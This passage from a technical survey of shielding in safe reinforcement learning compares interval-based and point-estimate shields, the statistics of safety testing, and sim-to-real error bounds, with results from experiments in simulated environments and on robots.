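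All of these shields require the exact transition probabilities. The optimistic and pessimistic shields use them to calculate m or M and the probability of the path so far, and the constructed shields use them to calculate the highest accident probability they would permit. None of the safety proofs would hold if point estimates were used instead. Heck and colleagues suggest that their shields could be combined with a learned model that has a formal accuracy guarantee. One option would be to calculate the worst case over every model within the intervals from section 3, but they don't develop or test this.

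### Fixed lists of allowed actions

A permissive controller gives the agent a fixed list of allowed actions for each state. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for computing such lists from a known model. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) extends the idea to interval MDPs.

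Their method looks for the lists with the largest total number of actions that are safe in every plausible model. Let y(s, a) be 1 if the list for state s contains action a, and 0 otherwise. For an accident limit p, the problem is to

maximise Σ y(s, a), subject to x(start) ≤ p and, for every listed action,

x(s) ≥ max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · x(s′).

Every state must have at least one listed action, and x is 1 in the bad states. In every other state s, x(s) is an upper bound on the accident probability if the agent always takes the most dangerous listed action and the adversary picks the worst plausible transition probabilities.

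In section 2's terms, x(s) is a violation budget that is the same every time the agent visits s. Huynh and colleagues state their guarantee for deterministic agents without memory, but the induction from section 2 extends it to any agent that picks from the lists, including one that randomises.

A small example from their paper shows how uncertainty shortens the lists. A robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. It can use a fast action once, or a safer, medium-speed action twice. The list contains only the fast action if each transition probability is uncertain by ±0.1, but contains both actions if the uncertainty falls to ±0.05.

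The optimisation is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Huynh and colleagues handle the adversary either by writing a separate constraint for every extreme distribution that the intervals allow, or by using linear-programming duality to replace the maximum with a few extra variables per transition. Both methods find equally permissive lists, but the number of constraints in the first can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. For an aircraft model with 640 states, the first method needed 2.8 million constraints and took 145 seconds, while duality needed about 60,000 constraints and took 4 seconds.

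The difficulty depends on more than the number of states. An obstacle-avoidance model with 113,000 states took only 3 seconds, while in a vehicle-navigation model, the time for the faster version rose from 0.6 seconds with 279 states to 43 minutes with 567. Across the four test domains, the lists contained between 67% and almost 100% of the available actions in states with more than one action. A single policy, which picks one action per state, would have used 24% to 50%.

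Fixed lists have advantages for a designer with a settable simulator, since standard learning algorithms can use them directly and the agent doesn't have to announce anything. If the intervals come from simulator samples, the guarantee carries over to the true system as in section 3. Huynh and colleagues leave combining fixed lists with reinforcement learning to future work.

The drawback is that the lists can't depend on what the agent has already done. With a limit of 0.2, the three-stage vehicle may have "fast" on its list in stage 1 or stage 2, but not both. If "fast" is on the stage 1 list, even a vehicle that went slowly in stage 1 must go slowly again in stage 2. Both solutions contain the same number of actions, so the optimisation doesn't favour the more rewarding one. Huynh and colleagues let designers give important actions more weight, but designers must then know beforehand which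 risks are worth taking.

Fixed lists also can't limit how often the agent picks an action. In the worked example with a limit of 0.25, a permissive controller has to leave "risky" off the list for L, so the agent loses the reward it could earn by randomising under the budget shield.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues describe an earlier interval-based shield with fixed lists as sound but overly conservative. Experiments by Heck and colleagues suggest that how much permissiveness a shield loses without memory depends heavily on the system. Removing the memory reduced the share of allowed actions from 66% to 24% in the small drone delivery system but made almost no difference in the power manager.

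## Do confidence intervals make shields safer? The experiments

An interval shield provably meets its accident limit if the intervals contain the true transition probabilities. The proofs don't show how often a plain estimate would have been good enough, or how much data an interval shield needs before it is useful. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues ran experiments on both questions in May 2026, building shields from simulator samples with and without intervals.

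### Six environments and four shields

The experiments used two versions each of three environments. In media streaming, the agent has to keep a buffer of data packets from emptying. At each step, a packet leaves with probability 0.7, and a new one arrives with probability 0.9 if the agent picks "fast" or 0.1 if it picks "slow". The agent loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. To keep the buffer level steady, the agent would have to pick "fast" in 75% of steps, but the safety rule allows only 50 fast actions in 100 steps. The second version replaces this count with a danger level that must not exceed 20. The danger level tends to rise after fast actions and fall slightly after slow ones.

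In the colour-bomb grid, the agent earns a reward each time it reaches a coloured area and then restarts from a random position. Outside the medic cells, it slips in 10% of steps and carries out one of the other four actions instead. The first version forbids stepping on a bomb, and the second uses the rule about bombs and medics from section 1. In Pacman, the ghost moves towards the player with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks one of its other moves at random. In the slippery version, 10% of Pacman's moves also go wrong.

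The table gives the number of states the shield has to consider. In the second media-streaming task, the abstraction leaves out the buffer, which reduces 44,440 possible observations to 2,222. The last column is the number of state-action pairs times 20,000, the largest number of draws used in the experiments. The Pacman figure is based on an assumed five actions.

| Environment | States for the shield | Accident limit | Simulator calls at 20,000 draws per pair |
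|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | 50% | 41.6 million |
| Media streaming with danger level | 2,222 | 50% | 88.9 million |
| Colour bomb | 225 | 50% | 22.5 million |
| Colour bomb with medics | 4,950 | 1% | 22.5 million |
| Pacman | 4,624 | 5% | 462.4 million |
| Slippery Pacman | 4,624 | 50% | 462.4 million |

In each environment, an agent trained with PPO under one of four shields:

- a shield computed from the exact transition probabilities,
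- a shield that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities,
- an interval shield for a designer who knows which transitions are possible,
- an interval shield for a designer who knows only the smallest probability that any possible transition can have.

Both interval shields had an overall confidence of 95%. The number of draws per pair ranged from 10 to 20,000, and each setting had three training runs with different random seeds. The results appear as curves averaged over these runs, without a table of values.

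### What happened as the data grew

With small and moderate samples, the point-estimate shield often exceeded the accident limit, although its agents tended to earn high rewards. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues single out Pacman as an example. Both interval shields stayed within the limit in the test episodes wherever they could be built.

In the colour-bomb grid, a point estimate can miss a real risk. An agent walking past a bomb slips onto it with probability 0.025. Ten draws from that cell miss this outcome 78% of the time, and the shield then treats the step as free of risk. With 1,000 draws, a miss is practically impossible.

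Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk makes the error worse, because it favours actions with lucky samples. Suppose all five actions in a state carry a 10% risk. After ten draws of each, there is an 88% chance that at least one action shows no accidents. The shield would then record the state as perfectly safe and recommend that action as the fallback.

Too little data affects an interval shield differently, because the designer can't build one. This happened in slippery Pacman, even with a limit of 50%. Suppose that each pair of state and action in Pacman has four possible next states, which makes about 92,000 intervals. After ten draws, a next state that never appeared could still have a probability of up to 78%, so the imaginary adversary can send the ghost almost anywhere. After 1,000 draws, this upper bound is 1.5%. A designer who doesn't know the graph also needs enough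 draws to rule out missing transitions, and this minimum differed between environments.

As the number of draws grew, the interval shields blocked fewer actions and their agents received higher rewards. With the largest samples, the rewards came close to those PPO achieved under the exact-model shield, though the best achievable reward could be higher.

Intervals therefore help most when the number of draws is moderate. With very few draws, the interval method may produce no shield, but the designer then at least knows to collect more data, whereas the point-estimate method produces a shield regardless. With very many draws, the two kinds of shield are nearly the same. The experiments also did not test a point estimate with a safety margin, such as a slightly tightened accident limit or the smoothing that Brorholt and colleagues use. They show that an unadjusted estimate is dangerous with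 little data, but not whether a simpler correction would work as well as intervals.

The first media-streaming task can't show whether one method is safer than another. Every fast action raises the count by exactly one, and the agent can always stay safe by choosing "slow". The unknown probabilities affect only the buffer, and the common margin from section 4 gives every buffer level the same budget, so an error in those probabilities doesn't change which actions the shield allows.

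### What 45 episodes can show

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues measured safety by running the agent for 15 episodes and counting how many satisfied the rule. If each of the three seeds contributes 15 episodes, the total is 45. Even if none contains an accident, the true accident probability per episode could be as high as 6.4% at 95% confidence, because an agent with that probability would still complete 45 episodes without an accident 5% of the time.

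This is enough for the four tasks with a limit of 50%, where 16 or fewer accidents in 45 episodes would confirm that the agent meets the limit. It falls just short for Pacman, where confirming the 5% limit takes at least 59 episodes without an accident. It is far too little for the colour-bomb task with medics, where confirming the 1% limit takes the 299 accident-free episodes mentioned in section 6, or 473 if one contains an accident.

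The test can err in both directions. An agent with an accident probability of 5%, five times the limit in the medic task, has a 10% chance of completing 45 episodes without an accident. An agent that meets the 1% limit exactly has a 36% chance of at least one accident, which would put its observed rate at 2.2% or more. The point-estimate shield's failures may also be due to chance. In Pacman, it takes six accidents in 45 episodes to show with 95% confidence that the agent exceeds the 5% limit.

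The summary curves average measurements taken during training, so they may use more than 45 episodes. But the policy kept changing during those episodes, so the average could be safe even if the agent was too dangerous for part of training.

Three seeds also provide little evidence that the intervals achieve their stated 95% confidence. Testing this would require repeating the whole sampling procedure many times and counting how many of the resulting shields were sound. With three sound shields out of three, the procedure's true success rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The proof supports the 95% figure, and the experiments mainly check that the program does what the proof assumes.

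The shaded bands around the curves show the standard deviation between seeds, which is easy to mistake for a margin of error. If all three runs are free of accidents, the band has no width. The textbook formula for a confidence interval,

p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ),

has the same flaw. Here p̂ is the observed accident rate and n the number of episodes, and 45 clean episodes give 0 ± 0. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many tools for analysing simulations rely on such approximations and so produce wrong intervals more often than they claim. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval from section 3 instead.

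### What an exact check would add

The experiments could have provided better evidence, because the true transition probabilities were available and were used to compute one of the shields. A model checker can use those probabilities to calculate a policy's accident probability without running any episodes. Brorholt and colleagues did this for their final policies with PRISM, a widely used model checker, so chance accidents in a few test runs couldn't distort their safety results.

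A budget shield makes the calculation larger, because the agent's choices depend on its remaining budget as well as on the state. Every budget can be rounded down to one of 1,000 levels, without going below the safety bound β. The shield stays sound, and the colour-bomb task with medics then has about 5 million combinations of state and budget, which is manageable. In Pacman, simulation is the better choice, because the trained network's output also depends on the coins and there are too many coin patterns to list. With 10,000 test episodes, up to 80 accidents would still confirm a limit of 1%, and the test would need few simulator calls compared with the hundreds of millions used for sampling.

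A sound shield must keep every policy it permits within the limit, but the experiments measured only the policies that PPO learned. An agent may stay within the limit because more risk would not increase its reward, even if the shield permits riskier policies that exceed the limit. With the true probabilities, a tester could check the shield itself by computing the highest accident probability of any permitted policy. For the point-estimate shield in section 2's worked example, this probability is 0.519, which exceeds the promised limit of 0.5. Because the calculation covers all permitted policies at once, it could use the abstraction without coins in Pacman.

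### The price in samples

Pacman has 4,624 abstract states and five actions, which gives 23,120 state-action pairs. Sampling each pair 10 times takes 231,200 simulator calls, sampling it 1,000 times takes about 23 million, and sampling it 20,000 times takes about 462 million. The largest sample would take about 13 hours at 10,000 calls per second, but almost 15 years at one call per second, which is a plausible speed for a physical machine.

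The extra draws narrow the intervals slowly. If we assume about 92,000 intervals, a ghost move with a true probability of 0.3 gets an interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.38 after 1,000 draws and 0.28 to 0.32 after 20,000. The adversary can use the most harmful end of each interval at every step of the game, so even a few percentage points matter.

Meggendorfer and colleagues used better statistics to cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude in their experiments, and Kueffner and colleagues later achieved a further large reduction. But a designer can't simply divide 462 million by these factors. The experiments of Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues already use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which account for part of the first saving. Also, Meggendorfer's and Kueffner's groups estimated only the best achievable value of a model, so they could skip some actions that a shield needs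 data on (section 3).

Knowledge of the system may further reduce the number of simulator calls. If the ghost's move doesn't depend on Pacman's move in the same step, the designer can estimate the ghost's behaviour once per state and use that estimate for all five actions. That cuts the largest sample to 92 million calls. Uniform sampling also uses more calls than necessary, because in many states Pacman and the ghost are so far apart that a rough estimate would be enough.

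### The earlier comparison with known probabilities

In their 2025 experiments, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall tested how well a budget shield works when uncertainty about the probabilities is not a factor. They compared PPO under the shield with three unshielded algorithms: ordinary PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO).

| Environment | States for the shield | Accident limit | Steps per episode (maximum) | Training steps |
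|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.1% | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small | 81 | 5% | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large | 900 | 5% | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 1% | 600 | 200,000 |
| Pacman | over 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 500,000 |

The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training in every environment. The evidence is stronger than in the 2026 study because the curves average ten runs and cover all of training. The ten bridge-crossing runs would include more than 3,000 episodes even if every episode had lasted the full 600 steps. The shield used the true probabilities, so the proof also applies without a statistical confidence level.

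The shielded agent earned high rewards in the bomb grids and bridge crossings (Section 4). It took longest in the bridge crossings, because it had to find the bridge in one version and a way around the lava in the other. In media streaming, safety and reward conflict, so the agent's reward improved but stayed below zero.

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the safety constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall suspected that strict limits slow these algorithms, and ran a second set of tests with a limit of 50% and three runs per setting. CPO then found the best policy in the small colour-bomb grid and in media streaming. It stayed roughly within the limit but found the policy much later than the shielded agent did. PPO-Lagrangian didn't converge in either environment. Neither algorithm converged within a million steps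 in either bridge crossing, the large colour-bomb grid or a second media-streaming task.

Some of this gap may come from the settings. PPO-Lagrangian started with a penalty weight of 10, so one accident initially outweighed ten successful trips to the goal. An agent trained this way may learn to avoid risk long before it learns to reach the goal. The shielded agent also started with more information, because its shield already contained the transition probabilities, while the other agents had to learn what was dangerous by trial and error. The comparison fairly tests the value of a known model, but it isn't evidence that shielded agents learn faster when all the agents start with the same information.

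In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) later compared the budget shield they had helped to design with a simpler one that also uses the exact probabilities. The simpler shield gives each time step a share of the accident limit, instead of having the agent divide budgets. It allows an action if the risk of taking it and then following the safest policy is below that share. Otherwise, it switches to the safest policy.

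| Environment | Accident limit | Budget shield: reward | Budget shield: accidents | Simpler shield: reward | Simpler shield: accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | −25.96 | 1.0% | −21.36 | 4.9% |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 0.933 | 2.2% | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| Colour bomb, large | 1% | 19.05 | 1.5% | 26.29 | 0.3% |
| Mini Pacman | 1% | 0.966 | 0.7% | 0.995 | 0.3% |

The simpler shield led to a higher reward in all four environments, although only the budget shield is proven to preserve the best achievable reward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the number of choices the agent faces, which grows with both the number of actions and the number of possible next states. The media-streaming result fits their explanation, since the agent under the budget shield used only a quarter of its permitted risk even though more risk would have earned more reward.

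Two of the accident rates are above the limit: 1.5% for the budget shield in the colour-bomb grid and 4.9% for the simpler shield in media streaming. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to empirical error. In their other tabular experiments, they averaged over the last 100 episodes of each of ten runs. If they did the same here, an agent exactly at its limit would produce a rate at least as high as the one reported about 8% of the time in either case, so their explanation is plausible. They could have checked it by calculating the accident probabilities exactly, since both shields use the true model.

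These results also affect how to read the 2026 curves, because some of the reward that an agent loses under an interval shield may not be due to the intervals. The fairest way to measure the reward lost to the intervals is to compare the agent with one trained in the same way under an exact-model shield, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues did.

### Why caution can backfire during exploration

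In the simulator experiments, pessimism about uncertain probabilities made the agents safer. Brorholt and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when the shield learned from the agent's own exploration. They compared pessimistic interval shields with less cautious ones, which used point estimates or read the intervals optimistically. In their antlion environment, the accident probability was 2.8% with a pessimistic shield and 6.0% with one of the less cautious shields. In the aircraft environment, it was just above 8% with the pessimistic shields and 5.2% with one of the less cautious ones. These figures are averages over 100 repetitions, and the accident probabilities were calculated exactly, so sampling error in the test episodes can't explain the reversal.

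The way the data were collected probably explains this. A pessimistic shield can keep an exploring agent on a familiar but dangerous route (Section 5). In the simulator experiments, however, every state-action pair had the same number of samples, so all the intervals were about equally reliable. A pessimistic shield therefore still tended to rank the actions correctly.

Suppose one route has a true accident risk of 8% and another has 5%. If the designer draws 1,000 samples of each and the observed rates match the true ones, the upper ends of the 95% intervals are 9.9% and 6.5%, so the shield ranks the safer route first. But if the samples come from an exploring agent instead, it might have taken the first route 5,000 times and the second only 40 times. With the same observed rates, the upper ends are then 8.8% and 16.9%, so the shield ranks the more dangerous route first.

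Recorded data can cover many actions or only a few. Galesloot and colleagues found that interval shields helped most when the dataset was small. This seems to contradict the aircraft result, but their data came from policies that chose actions at random half the time in three environments and 95% of the time in the fourth, so it covers many actions that a reward-seeking agent would neglect. A log from careful human operators would cover far fewer actions, and a pessimistic shield built from it could favour the operators' usual actions over safer ones they rarely tried.

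The studies differ in more than data collection. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues also has no violation budget, and it mostly used its fallback rule in the aircraft environment. A direct test would give the same budget shield the same number of samples in the same environment, once spread evenly using a simulator and once gathered by an exploring agent.

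## When the simulator differs from the real system

In the experiments in section 8, each agent acted in the same environment that supplied the shield's data. A designer who samples a simulator usually wants to run the agent on a real drone or robot. The soundness theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues covers the system that produced the samples, so if that system is a simulator, the 95% confidence applies only to accidents in the simulator.

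Drawing more samples doesn't correct a simulator's bias, and it can make the shield less safe. Suppose the simulator in the worked example from section 1 moves to L with probability 0.5, but the real system does so with probability 0.55. With the interval from 100 draws (section 3), an agent that uses its full budget for L has a real accident probability of 0.46, within the limit of 0.5. With 10,000 draws, the narrower interval no longer contains 0.55, and the real accident probability rises to 0.54.

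### How small errors add up

Let η be the largest total variation distance (section 3) between the simulator's next-state distribution and the real one, over all states and actions. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) works out the effect of such errors by tracking how much probability the two systems share.

Both systems start in the same state and follow the same policy. For each state, take the smaller of its real and simulated probabilities, and add these numbers up. The sum is called the overlap, and it starts at 1. From any given state, the two next-state distributions agree on all but η of their probability, so each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − η of the overlap. After T steps, the overlap is at least (1 − η)ᵀ. If a system that has had an accident stays in the bad state, any extra real accidents must lie outside the overlap. Therefore

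real accident probability ≤ simulated accident probability + 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ,

and the added term is at most Tη. With η = 0.001 and T = 100, Tη is 0.1, and the exact term is 0.095. A shield that keeps the risk at 1% in the simulator may permit a risk of about 10% on the real machine.

Lobel and Parr construct a two-state example that attains their bound. In a drone version, the simulated drone hovers forever, while the real one crashes with probability 0.001 per second. The real drone has a 9.5% chance of crashing within 100 seconds and a 97% chance within an hour.

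If simulator errors may account for half of a 1% limit over 100 steps, η can be at most 0.00005. Confirming that a single action in a single state has an unmodelled crash probability this low takes about 60,000 real trials without a crash, so in practice a designer has to justify η largely through engineering knowledge.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a less demanding measure, the average mismatch over the states that a policy visits in the simulator plus any mismatch in the starting states. This works for one fixed policy, but a shield has to cover every policy, so it needs the largest mismatch.

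### Widening the uncertainty sets

A designer who can justify a value of η can build it into the shield by adding every distribution within η of a plausible one:

𝒫_η(s, a) = all ν with TV(ν, μ) ≤ η for some μ in 𝒫(s, a),

where TV is the total variation distance. If the simulator's distribution lies in 𝒫(s, a), the real one lies in 𝒫_η(s, a). The soundness theorem holds for any such sets, so the accident limit now applies to the real system, with the same confidence as before.

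With intervals, the worst case is still easy to compute. The adversary chooses the worst plausible distribution as before, then shifts at most η of probability from the safest next states to the most dangerous one.

Suppose the designer knows the simulator's probabilities exactly for the drone in the gust and sets η to 0.01. The adversary moves 0.01 from "wind drops" to "crash", which raises the total risk of hovering from 0.1 to 0.2. The risk of landing rises from 0.15 to 0.16, so landing becomes the safest option. A designer with a limit of 0.12 can no longer build a shield, and more simulator samples won't help because the simulator's probabilities are already known.

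The next table uses the worked example, where the real probability of L is 0.55. The agent gets a reward of 1 exactly when it has an accident in L, so the last column gives both its accident probability and its reward.

| Draws from the simulator | Widening η | Highest budget for L | Real accident probability and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0.83 | 0.458 |
| 10,000 | none | 0.98 | 0.539 |
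| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.491 |
| Simulator known exactly | none | 1 | 0.550 |
| Simulator known exactly | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.500 |

If the simulator was right all along, the widening has cost reward for nothing. The agent then earns at most 0.455 instead of 0.5.

The calculated worst-case risk grows with the length of the run. If every step could lead directly to an accident, an η of 0.001 over 100 steps raises this risk to 9.5% for even a perfectly cautious policy, so no shield can meet a 1% limit. The designer can lower the calculated risk by excluding physically impossible transitions and widening the sets only where the simulator may be inaccurate, such as in the wind near buildings. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) criticises worst-case methods for producing overly conservative policies, and proposes adjusting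 the policy's risk level during deployment instead.

A simpler method keeps the sets unchanged and lowers the accident limit by Tη. In the worked example, only one step is uncertain, so the limit falls to 0.45 and the budget for L to 0.9, almost the same as with widened sets. On long runs, lowering the limit is more conservative than widening the sets, because it subtracts η for every step, even far from any danger, where moving a little probability between equally safe states wouldn't change the risk.

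### Missing details and uncertain observations

A safety abstraction can cause errors even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose a drone's shield ignores the battery charge, but the crash probability per second in a gust is 0.01 with a full battery and 0.03 with a weak one. If the designer draws all samples with a full battery, the interval narrows around 0.01, a third of the real risk late in a flight. With a settable simulator, the designer can easily check for this mistake by repeating the same gust with different charges and comparing the crash counts. But this works only for variables that the simulator includes. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can't prevent dangers that its model omits.

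The shields in the earlier sections also need to know the current state. A real drone estimates its position from sensors, and if the estimate is off by one cell, the program looks up the wrong safety bound. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) designed a shield for agents that can't observe the state exactly. It keeps a list, called the belief support, of all the states the system could be in. After each action, the program follows every possible transition from every state on the list, then removes the states that don't fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, it will still have a way to avoid the bad states and reach its target from every state on the new list. For example, if a drone could be in either of two cells and one of them has a building to the north,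 the shield blocks flying north until an observation rules out that cell.

This shield needs the transition graph but not the probabilities, so it doesn't need samples to estimate them. Like the classical shield, it allows no risk. Enforcing an accident limit above zero would require knowing the probability of each state on the list, and these probabilities can take infinitely many combinations of values. Carr and colleagues note that this is why no algorithm can find the reward-maximising policy in general, even with a fully known model. In their experiments, an agent that received the list but had no shield still made unsafe choices.

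The list of possible states is reliable only if the designer knows which observations each state can produce. If a camera facing a wall reports open sky, and the model treats that reading as impossible, the program removes the true state from the list.

Carr and colleagues also prove that their shield still avoids the bad states if the model contains transitions that don't exist in reality. The guarantee no longer holds if the model is missing a real transition, and a simulator may not reveal that one is missing. If real rotors sometimes fail and simulated ones never do, no number of simulator calls will show the failure. Widened sets cover the failure only if they include the state that follows it and η is at least as large as its probability. But a guarantee for endless runs depends on ruling out some transitions completely (section 3), so the designer has to decide which failures are impossible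 without being able to check this in the simulator.

### Dynamics that change over time

Friction, loads and wear can change the transition probabilities after sampling. The soundness theorem covers some of these changes, because the adversary may pick different probabilities each time the agent visits a state. If worn rotors double the drone's crash probability in a gust from 0.01 to 0.02, the interval from 1,000 draws in section 3 (0.004 to 0.021) still contains the new value, but the interval from 100,000 draws doesn't. Intervals wide enough for every load and degree of wear would make the shield very cautious, so some researchers estimate the current dynamics while the agent acts.

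Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this for simulated robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity change from one episode to the next. The agent doesn't observe these hidden parameters. A function encoder predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

predicted next state = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + bₖ · gₖ(s, a).

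The functions g₁ to gₖ are neural networks that Kwon and colleagues trained beforehand on a million recorded steps. During an episode, the program computes the weights b₁ to bₖ that best fit the formula to the transitions observed so far. This is a small least-squares calculation and requires no retraining. The policy also receives the weights as input, so it can behave differently on a slippery floor.

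At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every obstacle, the agent acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the program samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
3. It computes how far each predicted state is from danger and subtracts a margin for prediction errors.
4. It picks at random among the best actions that still have a positive score. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score.

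The margin comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to estimate how large the next one might be. With 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate δ of 2%, the program sets the margin to the 99th smallest error. An adaptive version adjusts the margin as the errors change.

The theorem limits the average share of steps with a violation, over a long run, to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ).

Here ε̄ is an unknown number between 0 and 1 that depends on how often the shield can find a safe action. Even if the shield can always find one, a δ of 2% allows an average of 20 violations in 1,000 steps. This bound is much weaker than an accident limit for a whole run. The theorem also assumes that the margin covers the prediction errors at the stated rate, but the program spends the first 100 steps of each episode collecting errors without applying the margin.

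Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks each, with three training runs per method and 100 test episodes per trained policy. They combined the shield with a training bonus for actions with low long-term cost. For the final tests, they set the hidden parameters outside the training range and added obstacles. The combined method kept violations low and achieved high returns. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO, section 6) also had few violations, but its returns were lower, even though it received the true hidden parameters as input. The shield ran its full check in 7% to 29% of steps, and the combined method increased the running time by 5% to 45%.

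*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes another adaptive shield, which infers bounds on unknown parameters from observations. It tracks the remaining safety budget, updating it as the agent makes these inferences.

### Collecting data on the real system

Accidents during sampling are harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine, which is why Brorholt and colleagues object to collecting data before there is a shield (section 1). Their objection may still apply to a designer who begins with a simulator, because checking the simulator against the real machine requires data from that machine. For example, reliably distinguishing a crash rate of 1% per second from one of 2% takes roughly 1,200 seconds of hovering in real gusts, with 12 to 24 crashes.

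Tangri and Calliess avoid most of this risk by collecting real data only with a baseline policy that is already known to be safe, such as the existing controller. Their method, Dejavu, uses these data to test a candidate policy trained in a simulator before it acts in the real system. It multiplies each recorded cost by a weight, the product of the ratios

probability that the candidate picks the action / probability that the baseline picks it

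over all steps so far. The weighted costs then have the same average as the candidate's own costs would have. The program computes an upper confidence limit for this average and approves the candidate once the limit is low enough. The confidence limit remains valid however often the program checks it, like the confidence sequences in section 3.

A poor simulator produces candidates that fail this test or need more data, but it can't make the test invalid. To cover a long series of updates, Dejavu divides a fixed total error probability among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. In the experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%.

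The main drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. In two of the three test environments, the data budget was 10 million steps, which would take a robot almost six days at 20 steps per second. If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to pick each of ten actions in a row, the weight reaches 1,024, and a few such runs can dominate the average. If the baseline never takes an action, its data contain no information about that action's consequences. Candidates therefore have to stay close to the baseline. The program also caps the weights, and the guarantee assumes that they never exceed the cap.

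Across 20 runs per environment, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its permitted rate, while CPO, which trained directly in the "real" environment, often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. Both environments in each test were simulations, and Dejavu assumes that the real dynamics stay fixed. It also approves one frozen policy at a time, whereas a shield covers an agent that is still learning. A designer could train the agent under an interval shield in the simulator and then use Dejavu to test the finished policy on baseline data.

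### Evidence from real machines

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have moved constrained policies from simulation to hardware, and the most detailed one doesn't use a shield. All the tests of budget, interval and adaptive shields described in this and earlier sections were run in simulation. Könighofer and colleagues describe the existing uses of shielding in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps.

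The hardware study, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), builds on domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many versions of a simulator with different physical properties. Keeping the average cost across these versions within the limit doesn't guarantee that the real system stays within it, even if every version is close to reality. In an example constructed in the paper, the most rewarding action leads to a costly state with probability 0.51 in every simulated version and 0.52 in reality. If the limit corresponds to 0.51, the trained policy always takes this action and breaks the limit in the real system.

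SPiDR therefore adds a penalty to the cost of each step:

training cost = ordinary cost + λ · disagreement.

The penalty increases with disagreement, which is the variance of the next states that several versions of the simulator predict, and λ sets the degree of caution. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations in which the predictions differ. The safety proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the mismatch between the simulator and the real system. If all versions made the same wrong prediction, the disagreement would be zero, so As and colleagues assume that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount.

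Each policy was trained only in simulation, then tested in five trials on a remote-controlled race car or ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. On the race car, domain randomisation also earned less reward than SPiDR because it often overshot the target, while SPiDR drove more slowly. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU, an earlier robust method used with its default settings, succeeded in 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

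In Tangri and Calliess's simulated comparison, SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu, even though they had tuned SPiDR's penalty for each environment. A designer without real data can't tune the penalty this way before the first deployment.

The hardware results from As and colleagues show that a margin for simulator error can make a large practical difference, but they can't confirm that a policy meets a strict accident limit. The paper reports average costs and falls. One policy had no falls in ten trials, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fall probability of up to 26%.
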